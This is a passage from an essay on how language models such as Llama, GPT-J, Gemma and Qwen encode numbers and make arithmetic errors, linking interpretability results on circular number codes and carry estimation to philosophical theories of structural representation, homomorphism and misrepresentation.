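The periods also depend on the notation. Models trained on addition in base 15 developed codes for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. Integers have no preferred base, so the circles partly reflect how people write numbers. This gives some support to the view that the states represent numerals, but it isn't decisive, because the beads on an abacus are grouped in tens and still stand for quantities.

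### One adder with several uses

Llama-3.1-8B uses the circles for questions about the calendar as well as for written sums. When Feucht and colleagues asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?", it converted August to 8, added 6 to get 14, and then converted 14 to February. The model also has a circular code for the twelve months, but it does not find the answer by moving six steps round that circle.

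When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model output the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches. It never output a month. When they did the same with month questions the model had answered incorrectly, it output the correct sum in 63% of cases, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month, so a wrong final answer doesn't show that the internal state for the sum was wrong.

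Switching off the 28 neurons in layer 18 cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%. Each cluster of these 28 neurons has its own period and pushes the activation along the matching circle. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 5 push in several directions, but their combined push points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The researchers could also change answers about months, weekdays and hours by moving the activation round circles found using sums alone. They had to make the circles ten times their natural size, which suggests that the later layers also respond to something else.

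In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found a looser kind of sharing in Gemma4-12B, a model that accepts images and text. They gave it addition and subtraction problems with answers from 0 to 99, typed or as pictures. For each of the four conditions, they found 22 directions in the activations at layer 43 that largely control the answer. Swapping the values along these directions between two problems swapped the answers in 69% to 86% of cases.

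The directions for typed problems worked poorly on pictures of the same operation, and vice versa, recovering 53.2% of the effect on average. After a single rotation and rescaling, they recovered 91.4% on problems the researchers had not used to fit the rotation, while a random rotation failed. Rotation and uniform rescaling preserve relative distances, so the number states are related to one another in much the same way in both formats, although the states themselves differ. This is the kind of evidence a structural theory needs, because the formats share mainly the pattern of relations.

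Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time. To test whether the shared pattern only prepares the next digit, Juan and colleagues isolated 13 directions that have no direct effect on the digit scores. Changing 52 to 57 along these directions left the first digit unchanged, and in tests of this kind the second digit changed as intended 77.6% of the time. The model evidently has the whole result available before it starts writing. The same arrangement appears when the model just repeats a number, so it isn't specific to addition.

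Circles explain much less of Gemma's behaviour than of Llama's, so a number code can be orderly without being a helix. The 11 directions that best match the waves recover 23% of the effect in Gemma4-12B, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B.

### Helix and heuristics

The two accounts mostly describe different things. The helix describes the activations that neurons read from and write to, while the heuristics describe what makes each neuron fire and which answers it promotes. The accounts appear to conflict because Nikankin and colleagues titled their paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark name an algorithm.

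The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 fit both the "bag" of heuristics and the helix. A neuron that fires for every sum with a certain last digit implements a modulo heuristic, and it also pushes the activation towards one side of a circle. Many such pushes add up to a position on the circle, so the "bag" and the helix can describe the same calculation. GPT-J's late neurons also fit both, since many raise the scores of numerals at regular intervals, often with the same period as the wave they respond to. A range heuristic, such as the one for answers from 150 to 180, could use the line or a slow wave.

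Researchers still disagree about how these models combine the operands. A network could rotate one helix by the other, which would use the relations among the number states. It could also have a separate neuron for each combination, like the "6 plus 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and produce an orderly result by something closer to a look-up table. Both methods start and end with the same circles. On Artiga's stricter reading of "use", only rotation clearly uses the order of the states, and no one has yet shown that these models do it.

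### Weak codes and wrong answers

If models depend on these codes, degrading the codes should cause mistakes. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) introduces a classifier that can decode a number only from a combination of waves. Across six models, it usually identified numbers in ordinary text with over 90% accuracy, except in the first and last layers. This means the models mostly represent the operands correctly, so many of their errors must arise later in the computation.

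Štefánik and colleagues next trained classifiers of this kind to read the correct result while a model was calculating. In Llama 3.2 3B, the classifiers did better on problems that the model went on to answer correctly than on those it got wrong. They suggest that accuracy may depend on how well the model maintains the wave pattern. But low scores on wrong answers could come from either a blurred code or a clear code for the wrong number, since a state that encoded 148 perfectly would also fail a test for 158.

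Their intervention has a similar difficulty. They took problems that three models had answered incorrectly and blended the activation with an artificial one that their classifier identified as the correct result. At the best settings, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. But the artificial activation contains both the right answer and a clean wave, and either could have caused the improvement. They also improved accuracy in four of six cases by leaving out layers whose output departed from the wave pattern. This is stronger evidence because leaving out layers adds no information about the answer.

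### Carries near a boundary

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, give a more precise account of one type of error. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 addition problems, each with three ten-digit numbers. The model writes one digit per token, starting from the left, so it must predict the carry from columns it has not yet reached.

Wen and colleagues define the "carry potential" $\Phi$ at a column by taking the sums of the digits in the columns to its right, dividing the nearest by 10, the next by 100 and so on, and adding the results. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, which gives

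$$\Phi = \frac{14}{10} + \frac{11}{100} = 1.51.$$

Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1. They propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with a small random error, whose standard deviation is $\sigma$, and then rounds down. If $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

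where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than $x$ standard deviations. The best fit to the model's off-by-one errors was $\sigma \approx 0.05$, with an $R^2$ of 0.80. At 1.51, an error is then practically impossible. For the hundreds column of 133 + 142 + 124, $\Phi$ is 0.99 and the formula gives a 42% chance that the model writes 4 instead of 3.

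The "noise" is whatever influences the estimate besides $\Phi$. It need not be random, because a network with fixed weights can make the same mistake every time. Two further tests support the account. When Wen and colleagues pushed activations along the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2, the digit changed after a smaller push in borderline states than in secure ones. They also trained classifiers to read the column's own sum and the carry potential, and used them to correct the model's digits. Replacing the estimated carry with the true one brought accuracy per digit to 96.0%, while replacing the estimated column sum with the true one brought it to only 90.5%. The carry estimate therefore seems to be the less reliable of the two. Much of the evidence comes from classifiers and two-dimensional plots, and the researchers have not located the circuit that estimates the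 carry.

GPT-J's errors seem to have a different cause, although their sizes suggest the same one. It gets 19.5% of two-number sums below 100 + 100 wrong, and when its wrong answer is a number, it is exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A forgotten carry would make an answer 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that sums needing a carry were not significantly more common among these errors than among the others. They attribute the errors to the last stage, where the wave with period 10 raises the scores of 85, 95 and 105 together. GPT-J's scores also tend to favour smaller numbers, so the answer 10 below the right one sometimes gets the highest score.

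### Multiplication errors

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested whether multiplication, which also requires carrying, produces the same pattern of errors. They used five small models and 16,991 problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. For two-digit multiplication in Qwen3.5-2B, the noise formula predicted the error rates worse than a flat line would ($R^2$ = -1.74). This isn't very surprising, since the carry potential can reach 17 in these problems but stays below about 3 when adding three numbers.

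Of 3,542 wrong tens digits from Qwen3.5-2B, 92.7% were odd or even like the correct digit, compared with about 44% expected by chance. For example, 48 × 39 is 1872, and an error of this kind would be 1892. A digit is determined by its remainders after division by 2 and by 5, so in these errors the model appears to get the first remainder right and the second wrong. That would fit a code made of separate circles, one of which has failed. In the two highest columns, by contrast, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one.

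Bolton and colleagues examined only the outputs, so the link to circles is a guess. The effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. The last two got under 30% of the problems right, which could hide it.

Despite all this, Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, though it got just 56.4% of the problems exactly right.

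### Small frequent errors and large rare ones

Larger models can give answers that are slightly wrong or far off. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several commercial models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. "Close carry" and misalignment errors together accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes made by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column sums to 9, or fails to carry when it sums to 10. In a misalignment error, it adds the numbers with one of them shifted sideways, so that 555555 + 123456 might come out as 5679006 instead of 679011.

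For numbers of 40 to 80 digits, Bie and colleagues counted the character changes needed to correct each wrong answer. For most models, the counts had one peak at a few changes, mainly from close carries, and another at many changes, mainly from misalignment. The count does not measure the size of the numerical error. A wrong carry into the first digit of a 40-digit number takes one change to correct but makes the answer wrong by $10^{39}$.

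For theories of content, the important difference is between frequent small errors and rare large ones. Average error can be the same for both, as in the case of two invented networks that each answer 10,000 sums.

| Network | Wrong answers | Size of each error | Exactly right | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Second | 100 | 50 | 99% | 0.5 |

The first network's answers are always close to the correct sum, but half of them are wrong. The second network almost always adds correctly, but does something other than addition on a few problems. The two score equally on a measure of closeness, while the second scores much higher on exact matches. If the second network's errors all fall on one recognisable type of problem, they also suggest another rule it might be following, which scattered errors of 1 would not.

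A single model can have both kinds of imperfection at different stages. According to Wen and colleagues, the model's internal estimate of the carry is slightly off on nearly every problem, and rounding usually removes the error completely. An estimate that is 0.02 too high makes no difference when the carry potential is 1.51, but when the carry potential is 0.99, the error pushes the estimate past 1 and the model writes the wrong digit.

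## Testing for an exact structure-preserving map

The strictest test of whether a network's states mirror addition requires a single map from the states to the numbers that preserves addition in every case. It does not measure how large or how frequent the network's errors are.

### Isomorphism, embedding and homomorphism

Two structures are isomorphic if they have the same form. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, gives the version that algebra uses. Take a set $X$ with an operation $*$ that combines any two members into a third, and a set $Y$ with an operation $\otimes$ of its own. An isomorphism is a function $f$ that pairs each member of $X$ with a different member of $Y$, leaves no member of $Y$ out, and satisfies

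$$f(x_1 * x_2) = f(x_1) \otimes f(x_2)$$

for every $x_1$ and $x_2$. Combining and then mapping therefore gives the same result as mapping and then combining. Logarithms, the basis of the slide rule, are an example, since $\log(xy) = \log x + \log y$.

An embedding satisfies the same equation and maps different members to different members of $Y$, but it can leave some members of $Y$ unused. A flawless adder for small numbers would have an embedding into the integers but not an isomorphism, because it has only finitely many states and there are infinitely many integers.

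A homomorphism only has to satisfy the equation, so it can send several members of $X$ to the same image. For example, replacing every whole number with its last digit is a homomorphism from ordinary addition to addition that drops the tens. The sums 36 + 59 = 95 and 6 + 9 = 15 both end in 5. This map loses a lot of information, since 5, 95 and 1,005 all become 5, but it always gives the correct last digit of a sum.

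### What would have to match in a network

For a network that adds, the condition is

$$f(s * t) = f(s) + f(t),$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the internal states for two operands, $*$ is the process that turns them into a state for the result, and $f$ assigns a number to each state. In GPT-J, on Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, $s$ and $t$ would be the helices for the two operands at the last token, $*$ would be the work of neurons in layers 14 to 18, and $s * t$ would be the helix for the sum.

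Even with this much detail, researchers have choices to make. They have to separate the contributions of the two operands, which are in the same list of numbers. The activations after 50 + 7 and after 44 + 13 will not be identical, so they also have to decide which differences to ignore. If the code for results differs from the code for operands, the test needs a separate map for each.

A system's structure depends on what one counts as its objects. The philosopher of science Roman Frigg gives the example of methane, whose four hydrogen atoms form a tetrahedron, in *Scientific Representation and the Semantic View of Theories* (2006). If the corners are the objects and the edges are relations between them, the structure has four members. If the edges are the objects, and two of them are related when they meet, it has six. These two structures of the same molecule are not isomorphic. Similarly,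 a researcher who treats single heuristic neurons as the elements will not find one element per number, but one who treats whole patterns of activation as the elements might.

The choice of $f$ needs limits too. Robert Cummins's chapter *Interpretational Semantics* (1989) explains that a machine adds if, under some interpretation of its buttons and display, entering two numbers normally leads it to display their sum. Without limits on interpretation, someone could "multiply" on an adding machine by taking whatever it displays to mean the product, but the interpreter would then be doing the multiplication. Cummins therefore requires that the system do the computing, though he admits he has no precise definition of this.

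A test for such a map can easily give a false positive in a language model. The activation at the equals sign already contains both 36 and 59 before the neurons combine them, so a flexible enough classifier could learn to read "95" from that activation by doing the sum itself. A fair test would fit a simple $f$ on some sums and evaluate it on others.

### Running the test on an invented adder

An invented network, the example adder, shows how the test works. It adds any two numbers from 0 to 99 correctly, except that its answer is 10 too low when both units digits are 8 or 9. Twenty of the hundred numbers end in 8 or 9, so the fault affects 20 × 20 = 400 of the 10,000 pairs, or 4%. Its 96% accuracy is close to that of Llama3-8B, which got 97% of its additions right, although real errors are less regular.

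Suppose the example adder has one state $s_n$ for each number $n$, and results up to 99 can serve as operands in further sums. Suppose also that the fault is in the state for the result, not in its conversion into a numeral. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes adds correctly but then gives the wrong month, and an error of that kind would not count against the map.

The obvious $f$ maps $s_n$ to $n$. For 28 + 39, the network ends in $s_{57}$, the same state as after 50 + 7, so the left side of the equation is 57 and the right side is 67. Since the equation has to hold for every pair, this one failure shows that the map is not a homomorphism to addition, even though 9,600 pairs are correct.

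The failure also affects longer sums, where the example adder's answer can depend on how the numbers are grouped, which never happens in real addition. The adder gives 58 for (28 + 39) + 1, because it adds 1 to 57, its wrong answer for 28 + 39. It gives 68 for 28 + (39 + 1), because it gets both 39 + 1 and 28 + 40 right.

Perhaps a different $f$ would work, on which the states stand for other numbers than their labels suggest. A little algebra rules this out. The network gets 0 + 0 right, so $f(s_0) = 0$. It also never makes a mistake when adding 1, so $f(s_n)$ must be $n$ times $f(s_1)$. The faulty sum then gives

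$$57\,f(s_1) = 28\,f(s_1) + 39\,f(s_1) = 67\,f(s_1),$$

which is possible only if $f(s_1) = 0$. The one exact homomorphism from the example adder to ordinary addition therefore assigns 0 to every state. Using separate maps for operands and results doesn't help, because each map would have to assign the same number to all its states.

There is an informative exact map if the target is coarser. The errors are always exactly 10, so the last digit is always right, and the map from each state to its last digit passes on all 10,000 pairs. If content required an exact homomorphism, the states could represent last digits but not the sizes of numbers, even though 96% of the answers are exactly right. (The states also match, perfectly, the odd rule that the network follows, but that rule is a rival to addition.)

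### Lost detail and wrong answers

Philosophers of science faced a similar problem in explaining how scientific models represent. Many took models to be mathematical structures that represent a system by sharing its structure. Isomorphism is too strict for this, because models leave things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Representation* (2016) lists the looser maps that philosophers proposed instead, including embeddings, homomorphisms and partial isomorphisms, which leave some relations undecided.

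A homomorphism can lose detail and still preserve structure. In Isaac's example, a picture in linear perspective, many points in the scene map to one point in the picture, but a point between two others generally stays between them. Similarly, the map to last digits merges numbers without getting any sum wrong. The example adder has separate states for 57 and 67 but enters the wrong one, so its error is not a loss of detail.

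Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, argues against reducing representation to isomorphism or similarity, partly because such accounts cannot deal with misrepresentation. If a model represents something only by matching its structure, then a model that doesn't match can't represent it inaccurately, because it doesn't represent it at all. Frigg agrees, and thinks the looser maps do little better. On this objection, an exact test can't show that the network in the example adder is wrong about 28 + 39, because failing the test would mean that the network doesn't represent addition at all.

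### Separating content from target

Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, replies that a representation's content and its target are determined separately. Homomorphism determines the content, which is the range of structures the representation could correctly stand for. A "representational mechanism", either someone's intentions or a causal process, selects the target, which is what the representation is actually about. If the target is outside that range, the representation misrepresents it.

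Pero and Suárez (2015), in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, illustrate this with a model $B$ that fits structures $A_1$ and $A_2$ but not $A_3$ or $A_4$. If the mechanism selects $A_3$ as the target, then $B$ misrepresents $A_3$ and does not represent $A_4$ at all. Similarly, if training on correct sums makes ordinary addition the example adder's target, then the network misrepresents addition, because its states fit only last digits and a few other structures.

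This makes error possible, but only for the network as a whole. The network misrepresents addition, so its correct answer to 50 + 7 is as much a part of that misrepresentation as its wrong answer to 28 + 39. To count one answer as right and the other as wrong, we need to distinguish correct representation from misrepresentation in single states.

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, uses a chess program to distinguish a representation's target from its content. The program is evaluating a series of moves and needs to represent the board as it would be afterwards. Instead, it represents a different position, which happens to be a stalemate, and so it rejects the move it was considering. The target is the position the program needs to represent, and the content is the position it does represent. An error is a mismatch between the two. The same representation would be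 correct if the program were evaluating the other position, so it is not wrong in itself.

On this account, the state after 28 + 39 has the content 57 and the target 67, so it is in error. The same state after 50 + 7 is correct. Cummins also distinguishes forced from unforced errors in *More about Error*, another chapter of the book. An error is forced when the system has no representation of its target. A zoologist who knows about voles but mistakes one for a mouse makes an unforced error. The example adder's error is also unforced, because the adder has a state for 67 and reaches it from 60 + 7. A bag of heuristics that could not distinguish 158 from 168 would have no state for 158 alone, so its error would be forced.

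This ordinary description of a wrong sum assumes that the state already has the content 57. On a structural theory, the state must get that content from its relations to the other states, and those relations do not exactly match the relations among the numbers. Either the 9,600 correct pairs fix the content despite the other 400, or something other than structure fixes it. In the 1989 chapter, Cummins was willing to accept an imperfect match, and wrote that failed representation counts as misrepresentation "when the failure isn't too bad".

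Pero and Suárez think Bartels has in effect given up the structural theory. If the mechanism can select a target that the model doesn't fit, then the mechanism makes the model a representation of that target, and homomorphism is not necessary. Structure also cannot explain the mistake of someone who takes $B$ to be about $A_2$ when it is about $A_1$, because $B$ fits both equally well.

This objection is weaker against a theory that already includes exploitation, because such a theory does not rely on structure alone. The network's training and its use of its states could serve as the mechanism. But the theory still has to explain what structure contributes when the match is imperfect.

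### Omitting facts and inventing them

Pero and Suárez also divide inaccurate models by the type of inaccuracy. A model "abstracts" if it leaves out a relation that holds in the target, and "pretends" if it includes one that doesn't. A model that does both to the same things "simulates" them. In the billiard-ball model of a gas, for example, the balls are hard and shiny, which molecules are not, and they have nothing that corresponds to the gas's viscosity.

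A standard homomorphism from the target to the model carries every relation in the target over to the model, so the model can add relations that the target lacks (pretence) but can't leave any out (abstraction). Pero and Suárez believe that most if not all scientific models abstract, so they conclude that requiring even this weak map is too strong a condition for representation.

A wrong sum involves both types of inaccuracy. "Add up to 67" and "add up to 57" can be treated as two relations that a pair of numbers can have. The numbers 28 and 39 have only the first relation, but the example adder's states for them have only the counterpart of the second. The network therefore omits a relation that holds between the numbers and includes one that doesn't. This happens whenever an adder gives a single wrong answer, because that answer replaces the right one. If the network gave no answer for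 the 400 pairs, it would only abstract.

A wrong sum would break the map in either direction. A relational map from states to numbers, the direction used for $f$ above, would allow the states to lack some relations that hold among the numbers, but not to have extra ones, such as a wrong sum.

Bartels suggests loosening the condition further, so that some relations need not carry over. Pero and Suárez object that the result is no longer a condition. It would admit the example adder, but also a network that got only 4% of its sums right. Bartels, whom they quote, accepts that content shrinks as fewer relations carry over, until "no content will be left", but we can't work out from this how much remains at 96%.

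These maps can serve more modestly as standards of accuracy. In *The structural view of representation*, Ghins defends isomorphism or homomorphism as a necessary condition for a representation to succeed, which allows for representations that fail. This seems right for arithmetic. An exact homomorphism is a good definition of a perfect adder, but a network shouldn't have to meet that standard to have any numerical content.

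### Isaac's two levels of precision

Isaac thinks the distinction between isomorphism and homomorphism has "generated more heat than light", because researchers make claims about isomorphism at two levels. At the formal level, they compare a mathematical model of the representation with a mathematical model of its target, and the comparison has to meet the standards of a proof. At the theoretical level, they claim only that both sides have elements and relations, that the relations mirror one another, and that something explains why, such as a mechanism connecting the two sides. This looser claim doesn't depend on any particular type of map.

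Isaac gives an example of how assuming shared structure can be useful before anyone can say what the map is. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They knew that the wiring from the eye preserved some of the structure of the scene, but not which features the cells responded to. They tried spots of light and other images without success. Then someone pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. Hubel and Wiesel found that the cells responded to edges moving at particular orientations.

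Isaac expects any mathematical model of a physical system to be partial and idealised, which suits some of the evidence about number codes. The helix fits GPT-J's activations only approximately, and Qwen3-4B's estimate of the carry seems to be slightly off, so neither would pass a test for an exact match. On Isaac's view, these mismatches are no reason to deny that the formulas and the networks share structure.

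It helps less with a patchwork of rules that work on some problems and fail on others. The state after 28 + 39 is not a noisy version of the state for 67. The network is off by 10 on the same 400 pairs every time, and measuring its states more carefully would not remove those errors.

Isaac's main reason for tolerance also applies only to the network. The reason is that the world doesn't come already divided into elements and relations, so any formal structure is one model of it among many. But the integers under addition are already a mathematical structure, so only the network needs a model. In modeling it, we can choose which activations count as the same state. Counting the state after 28 + 39 as a state for 67 would correct that sum, but the network is in the same state after 50 + 7, and that sum would then be wrong.

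At the theoretical level, we could still say that the example adder's states mostly mirror addition, though Isaac gives no limit on the number of exceptions. The formal level allows none. We could instead keep the exact standard and apply it to fewer sums. If neither operand ends in 8 or 9, the adder gets all 6,400 sums right. But the exact match fails when results become operands, because 4 + 4 and 4 + 5 give 8 and 9, and the network outputs 7 for 8 + 9.

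## Partial isomorphism and the content of single heuristics

We can keep every number and leave some facts about them open, instead of applying the exact test to fewer numbers. The logicians Irene Mikenberg, Newton da Costa and Rolando Chuaqui introduced "partial structures" in 1986 to allow for incomplete knowledge. Da Costa, Steven French and Otávio Bueno later used them to explain how scientific models relate to the world.

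### Relations with three parts

*On Representing the Relationship between the Mathematical and the Empirical* (Bueno, French and Ladyman 2002) defines a partial structure as one in which each relation $R$ has three parts. $R_1$ contains the cases in which the relation holds, $R_2$ those in which it doesn't, and $R_3$ those left open. For the relation "knows" within a group of people, $R_3$ would contain the pairs for which it hasn't been established whether the first person knows the second.

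A partial isomorphism between two such structures is a one-to-one matching $f$ that leaves no member out and satisfies

$$R_1(x,y) \leftrightarrow R'_1(f(x),f(y)) \quad\text{and}\quad R_2(x,y) \leftrightarrow R'_2(f(x),f(y))$$

for every $x$ and $y$. If nothing is open on either side, this is ordinary isomorphism.

For addition, the relation holds among three numbers when the third is the sum of the first two. In the example adder, it holds among three states when the network combines the first two and ends in the third. Suppose the adder has a state for every number from 0 to 198 but accepts operands only up to 99.

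| Case | In the example adder | In arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 50 + 7 = 57 | holds | holds |
| 28 + 39 = 57 | holds | does not hold |
| 28 + 39 = 67 | does not hold | holds |
| 150 + 20 = 170 | open | holds |

The two middle rows and the last row each rule out a partial isomorphism. Lutz (2019) points out in *Generalizing empirical adequacy II* that a partial isomorphism has to match open cases exactly with open cases. It therefore suits two structures with the same gaps, such as two street maps that omit the same streets, but arithmetic has no gaps.

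Bueno and colleagues also define a looser map, the partial homomorphism, which works in one direction only. Whatever holds in the first structure must hold in the second, and whatever fails in the first must fail in the second, but a case that is open in the first can go either way in the second. They extend this to operations that have no result for some inputs. If $g$ is such an operation on the network's states and $g'$ is addition, the map has to satisfy

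$$f(g(x,y)) = g'(f(x),f(y))$$

only where $g$ has a result. This deals with 150 + 20, which the adder cannot accept as a problem at all.

### Gaps and errors

If we also treat $g$ as undefined for the 400 faulty pairs, the obvious map from $s_n$ to $n$ becomes a partial homomorphism. This resolves the problem with longer sums. The adder still gets 8 from 4 + 4 and 9 from 4 + 5, but the equation no longer applies to 8 + 9.

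However, the adder does have a result for 28 + 39. It always ends in $s_{57}$, which is wrong. Bueno and colleagues use $R_3$ to represent incomplete information, but the information here is complete. If $R_3$ stands for what we don't know, the match no longer holds once someone runs the adder on 28 + 39.

Other logicians interpret the third part more broadly. *Some model-theoretic results on the 3-valued paraconsistent first-order logic QCiore* (Coniglio, Gomez and Figallo, 2018) uses it for cases whose status is "dubious or contradictory". That doesn't describe the faulty sums either, because the adder's answer is consistent. *Identity Conditions, Idealisations and Isomorphisms* (French, 2021) defends partial structures against a challenge based on idealisations, the deliberate falsehoods in scientific models. But a physicist who models a gas as billiard balls knows which features of the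 balls to ignore, whereas nothing in the example adder marks its 400 wrong answers as ones to ignore. The adder uses $s_{57}$ in the same way whether the state came from 50 + 7 or from 28 + 39.

Moving errors into $R_3$ also makes the test far too easy. A network that answers 0 to every problem gets 0 + 0 right. If we treat its operation as having no result for the other 9,999 pairs, it passes too.

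Bueno and colleagues concede that any two structures have more partial isomorphisms than full ones. They reply that scientists use pragmatic criteria, such as simplicity and the aims of their research, to discard the uninteresting matches. This is reasonable for choosing a model but less satisfactory as an account of content, because what a network's states represent would then depend on the interests of the people studying it.

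We therefore need to know how much of addition the match covers. We measure coverage as the share of problems for which $g$ has a result, which is 96% for the example adder and 0.01% for the network that always answers 0. Counting cases of the relation instead would make the two networks look almost equally good. Each of the 10,000 pairs has 199 possible results, which makes 1,990,000 cases, and a wrong answer gets only two of them wrong. The example adder would agree with arithmetic in 99.96% of cases and the network that always answers 0 in 99.0%, because nearly all the agreement is about results that are not the pair's sum.

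Even a count of problems depends on whether common sums should weigh more than rare ones. A single figure also may not show that a network uses different procedures for different inputs.

### What one heuristic preserves

The division into three parts works better for a single heuristic. If the neuron for results from 150 to 180 were perfectly reliable, its activity on 226 - 68 would rule out every result outside that range and leave open which of the 31 numbers inside it is right. The excluded results go into $R_2$, the 31 candidates into $R_3$, and $R_1$ is empty. The candidates are open because of how the neuron works, not because researchers lack information about it. Since every exclusion is correct, this is a partial homomorphism to subtraction with no hidden errors.

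An operation with missing results could not express this. Lutz objects that such an operation has either an exact value or none, while a measurement, of light intensity for example, usually gives an interval. Lutz's alternative, the "approximation set", lets an operation have a set of possible values for each input. The value for 226 - 68 could then be the set of numbers from 150 to 180.

Mapping each number to its last digit preserves addition exactly, as the example adder showed. Ten reliable heuristics, one for each last digit, would give the same homomorphism onto arithmetic modulo 10.

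Ranges don't preserve addition. If we divide the numbers into blocks of ten and label each block by its lowest number, 36 is in block 30 and 59 is in block 50. Their sum, 95, is in block 90, although 30 + 50 is 80. The blocks preserve only a rough order, since a smaller number is never in a higher block than a larger one, but the two may share a block. A single neuron that is active only for 150 to 180 preserves even less, because it is inactive for both 100 and 200 and so doesn't distinguish them.

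However, a range and a last digit can together determine a number. Suppose that some neurons confine 36 + 59 to a window of consecutive integers, and others fix the last digit as 5. (These windows are illustrative, not measured.) Ten consecutive integers include each last digit once, so the window from 90 to 99 leaves only 95, as does the window from 87 to 96. Twenty consecutive integers include each one twice, so the window from 86 to 105 leaves 95 and 105. In general, a window of $w$ integers and a remainder after division by $m$ leave $w/m$ candidates, rounded up or down if $w/m$ isn't a whole number.

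The range from 150 to 180 contains 31 integers, so knowing the last digit narrows the result to three or four of them. For a last digit of 8, these are 158, 168 and 178. Knowing that the result is even then adds nothing, because the last digit already determines that. For the same reason, circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 can together determine only the last digit. The remainder after division by 3 does help, because the combination of last digit and remainder repeats only every 30 numbers. Together they identify every number in the range except 150 and 180, which have the same last digit and remainder.

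This also suggests how a network could be wrong by exactly 10. For 28 + 39, a last digit of 7 and a window from 60 to 69 give 67. If the window instead runs from 55 to 64, the same last digit gives 57, which is the example adder's answer. We could then say that the network represents the last digit correctly and the size incorrectly, provided each of these local matches has its own content.

### Detectors and structural representations

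A heuristic neuron looks more like a detector than a map. Philosophers call a state an "indicator" of a condition if the state makes it certain, or nearly certain, that the condition holds. Many structural theorists think structural representations are different in kind from indicators, and better. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, argue that the two differ only in degree.

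Nirshberg and Shapiro's main example is a series of spring scales. The first spring stretches by one centimetre for each additional gram and doesn't move in between. It can't distinguish some weights, but its length still mirrors weight well enough for a grocer. The next spring stretches only every two grams, the next every four, and so on, until the last one stretches only once, at 100 kilograms, and is therefore a switch. Since no step in the series seems to turn a structural representation into something else, they conclude that an indicator is a very coarse structural representation.

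All the springs preserve order, whereas the neuron for 150 to 180 is inactive both below and above its range. The neuron still meets Nirshberg and Shapiro's condition that every change in the representing state goes with some change in the thing represented. But this condition is very weak, because any neuron whose activity depends entirely on the result satisfies it, including one active only for 3, 88 and 141.

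Nirshberg and Shapiro don't expect resemblance alone to determine content. The curved metal strip in a thermostat may mirror air pressure as well as temperature, and it represents temperature because the thermostat uses it to control the heating. A cell in a frog's visual system fires for both flies and small pellets, and theorists say it represents flies because of the tongue movements it controls. Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that content depends heavily on use in both kinds of theory. The neuron in question is used to raise the scores of numerals from 150 to 180. That favours a range over the single number 158, but it leaves open whether the range is of numbers or numerals.

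Nirshberg and Shapiro take a further example from Shea that bears on the whole collection of neurons. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Someone could order the calls by how high up each predator usually is, but the monkeys don't use such an order. Nirshberg and Shapiro agree with Shea that the set of calls is therefore not a structural representation, although they think each individual call is one. Direct heuristics are much the same, because the neurons can work without anything using the order among them. One neuron raises the scores of numerals from 150 to 180 and another might do so for 180 to 210, but neither effect depends on the second range being higher than the first.

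Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, thinks the dispute persists because philosophers use "structural representation" for four different things.

| Kind | What mirrors the target | Possible example in a network that adds |
|---|---|---|
| Structural map | The parts of a single state | No obvious example |
| Structural simulation | The steps from one computational state to the next | A whole adder |
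| Structural space | The order of an indicator's possible states | An activation that rises with the number |
| Structural dynamics | The times at which an indicator changes | A single heuristic neuron |

Facchin once argued that indicators are structural maps, but now rejects this because no single state of an indicator has parts that mirror its target. On/off indicators qualify only under the last heading. A neuron that reliably detects results from 150 to 180 would switch on and off over a series of prompts as the results moved into and out of that range. This correspondence is real, but it doesn't involve addition. The equation $f(s*t) = f(s)+f(t)$ concerns the steps of a calculation, so it describes a structural simulation, of which a single neuron is only a small part.

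Real neurons activate to varying degrees, but this does not by itself make them structural spaces. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) warn against always reading a stronger activation as more of some property. When a property doesn't come in degrees, they take activation strength to reflect how strongly the input supports the property's presence. A result is either between 150 and 180 or not, so stronger activity in this neuron need not go with a larger number.

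Facchin also separates the question of whether a state represents anything from the question of what it represents. The spring scales mainly concern the first question. Even if Nirshberg and Shapiro are right about the scales, that doesn't settle what the neuron represents.

### Labels that fit 60% of the time

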